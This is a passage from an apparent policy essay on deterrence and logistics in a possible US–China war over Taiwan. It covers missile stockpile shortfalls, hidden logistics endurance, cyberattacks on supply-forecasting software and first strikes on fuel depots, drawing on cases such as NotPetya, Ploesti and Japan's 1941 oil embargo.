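Writing about Taiwan shows the same preference. CIMSEC, a site on naval affairs, quotes the analyst Ian Easton, who finds that Chinese authors worry about a long blockade or bombing campaign because it would give the United States and other democracies time to intervene. The article uses a campaign length of 15 days, which some scholars think is what the Chinese military wants.

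A state can want a short war without expecting one. In *How Chinese Leaders Conceptualize Protracted War* (Rice and Rinaldi, 2025), Rice says that many Chinese sources imply that a war with the United States would be long, although they often avoid the word "protracted". According to Army Recognition's *China Adapts Russia-Ukraine War Lessons to Shape Taiwan Invasion Planning*, an American government assessment from December 2025 concluded that the Chinese military had stopped expecting a quick invasion and was preparing for a long, intense war, partly because of Russia's failures in Ukraine. Fravel (2024), a scholar of China's military, cautions that very few, if any, authoritative Chinese assessments of the war in Ukraine are public. Outsiders therefore mostly have to infer what China expects.

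By Mearsheimer's logic, expecting a long war should make China more cautious, but preparing for one could make it bolder. The War College volume reports that each Chinese service has improved its supply, but equipment repair and medical care remain weak. Predictive maintenance would address the repair problem.

Some American analysts want Taiwan to deter China by threatening a long war. The Washington research institute CSBA (2014) proposed "deterrence through protraction", with guerrilla-style campaigns at sea and in the air and layered defenses on land. Faulhaber likewise argues that Taiwan should draw out a war until China decides that occupation is not worthwhile.

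The prospect of a long war deters an attacker only if the attacker expects to lose it or find it unbearable. Yang Xin, a Chinese scholar whom Rice discusses, argued in 2021 that China could now outlast Japan in a stalemate at sea. The CSIS briefing puts China's shipbuilding capacity at 230 times that of the United States. If Chinese leaders think a long war would favor them, Taiwan gains less by threatening one. In the attrition models, a government with a casualty limit needs ever larger increases in weapons to keep up with its enemy, which is a further problem for the United States.

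China and the United States may start a war without expecting it to be long. CNAS (2023), a Washington institute, argues that both plan for quick, decisive results even though a long war is increasingly likely. *Pathways to Protraction* (Greitens, 2025) reports that American military and policy circles were discussing a long war more often by 2025.

### The window of vulnerability

The war with Iran used up missiles that the United States would need against China. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026), CSIS describes a "window of vulnerability" that will stay open until stocks return to prewar levels and then reach the higher levels planners want. Al Jazeera's *Rebuilding US weapons stockpile may 'take years' post-Iran war* quotes CSIS's estimate that each step will take several years. If Chinese leaders think the United States would run short of missiles sooner now than after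 it rebuilds its stocks, they have a reason to act before the window closes.

The shortage also affects the countries closest to China. Al Jazeera reports that the US Navy paused $14 billion in weapons sales to Taiwan, and CSIS notes that 400 Tomahawks for Japan may arrive late.

The Pentagon rejects the concern. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military "has everything it needs", according to IBTimes UK's *'China Is Watching'*, but a spokesman would be unlikely to reveal a weakness to China. CSIS also suggests that recent American combat experience may help deter China while stocks recover. President Trump, by its account, considers winning the current war more important than saving missiles for one that may never happen. Another CSIS study, *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, warns that focusing on munitions alone overlooks larger problems, such as defending bases.

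The Taiwan game suggests that the window is wider for some weapons than for others. The LRASM, one of the first missiles to run out in the game, is not among the seven that CSIS lists as heavily used against Iran. Tomahawks are on the list but hardly mattered in the game's first three weeks. JASSM-ERs did matter, and American forces fired about 1,100 of them at Iran, more than twice the number that the briefing allots to the Pacific. The interceptors that protect bases would matter from the first day. In *Munition Inventories* (November 2026), Park still judged a few stocks critically short and others in good shape.

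China had not attacked Taiwan by early December 2026. This is weak evidence against the warning, because the window will stay open for years and China may have other reasons to wait.

### Endurance that the enemy cannot see

Chinese analysts can estimate American missile stocks from public budget documents, as CSIS does, but they cannot easily estimate how much longer software would let American forces fight. In the example of the attacker with a prize worth 100, both sides' logistics improved by 10% and deterrence held. If the attacker knows only about its own improvement, it expects the war to cost 67.5 and attacks. The war then costs it about 74, because the defender's hidden improvement makes the war longer.

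An attacker knows more about its own supply system than about its enemy's. If both sides adopt the same tools, the attacker will count all of its own gain in endurance but only part of the defender's, which could weaken deterrence. Software could also strengthen deterrence by showing an attacker that its plan needs more fuel than it has. This would require planners to enter realistic assumptions, which Russia's planners lacked in 2022.

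A defender can show what its logistics software achieves without revealing the software. It can fly many sorties in an exercise, or move a brigade across an ocean faster than before. An enemy can also see large stocks near a likely battlefield. *Battlefield Algorithm* (DeJesus, 2025) gives the example of an American depot at Sagami in Japan, which holds medical supplies and equipment ready for use. The enemy cannot tell from an exercise whether software or hard work produced the result, but seeing the result is enough for deterrence.

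Governments often prefer to keep details about endurance secret, as they do in peace talks. Fox News reported that American officials sought redactions to the TIDALWAVE report. The published summary redacts several Chinese weaknesses but leaves a detailed list of American ones readable.

### Attacks on the software

DeJesus, an Army sergeant major, wants supply planners to combine live data from drones, sensors and satellites with historical records, and to bring civilian contractors into the system. Each connection that improves the forecasts also gives an enemy another way to break into the system. DeJesus names cyberattacks as a threat to supply lines and expects AI to help planners work around the disruption, but he does not discuss attacks on the AI itself.

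False data could do more damage than a shutdown, because crews notice a shutdown. By the Poisson formula, a unit that expects two pump failures and packs two spares has a 32% chance of running short. If a hacker deletes half the failure records, the software predicts only one failure and puts the risk at 8%, which the planner accepts. The real risk is still 32%, and nobody learns of the error until the unit has deployed and run out of pumps.

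China faces the same danger. Greenway and Gustafson list the logistics databases of China's Joint Logistics Support Force as a target, and expect that cyberattacks and jamming would force China's military to use less efficient systems. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI could make attacks on supply chains more powerful. They also worry that victims may not be able to identify an attacker, which would weaken any threat to retaliate. Their argument is general, and their examples come mainly from the nuclear field.

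The best evidence of what a cyberattack on logistics can do comes from commerce. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which several Western governments blamed on Russia, spread from Ukrainian tax software to the shipping company Maersk. Maersk rebuilt its computer network in about ten days, and its chairman said staff working by hand had kept the drop in volume to about 20%. An army could limit the damage in the same way if it still trained clerks to work without the software, but not if it had cut those clerks to save money.

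A vulnerable network can also undermine deterrence before anyone attacks it. An attacker that believes it can disable the defender's supply system may once again hope for a quick win.

### Striking supply first

In 2018, Mearsheimer argued that if two armies depend on networks that cyberattacks can disable, the side that strikes first might paralyze the other. But striking first would gain nothing if the victim could still retaliate in kind. He said he did not know which was true.

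The war in Ukraine provides some evidence on this question. About an hour before the 2022 invasion, a cyberattack that Western governments attributed to Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine's army kept fighting and began receiving Starlink terminals within days. One failed attempt does not settle the question, especially because it targeted communications rather than supply.

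Missiles are a more familiar threat to depots. Foreign Affairs describes a scenario in which China opens a war with a surprise attack on the few large bases where American ships and aircraft gather. Heritage's analysts consider the American stocks at Guam and at Kadena in Japan especially exposed. A defender with 100 days of fuel in two depots would lose all of it to an attacker who could destroy four sites before the defender reacted. If the fuel were spread evenly over ten depots, 60 days' worth would survive. Logistics software would therefore make a first strike more rewarding if it concentrated stock to save money, and less rewarding if it managed many small depots.

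Heritage analysts Greenway, Gustafson and Fein (2026) argue in *Chapter 7* that the United States must begin "now" to degrade China's oil reserve and long-range missile capacity, using a wide range of economic and other tools, and make disrupting them a priority as soon as China attacks. They expect this to strengthen deterrence.

The 1943 American raid on the oil refineries at Ploesti, Romania, is a poor example of the value of attacking fuel. The Americans lost more than 50 of their 177 bombers, and the refineries soon made up the lost output by using spare capacity. The Heritage Foundation nevertheless named TIDALWAVE after the raid and treats it as proof that attacking fuel works.

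Restricting a state's supplies before a war can also lead it to attack sooner. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan had enough in reserve for about two years, and less if it went to war. Its leaders chose to attack while they still had fuel, although many of them doubted they could win a long war. China has far more oil of its own than Japan had, but a government whose reserves are shrinking has the same reason to attack before they run out.
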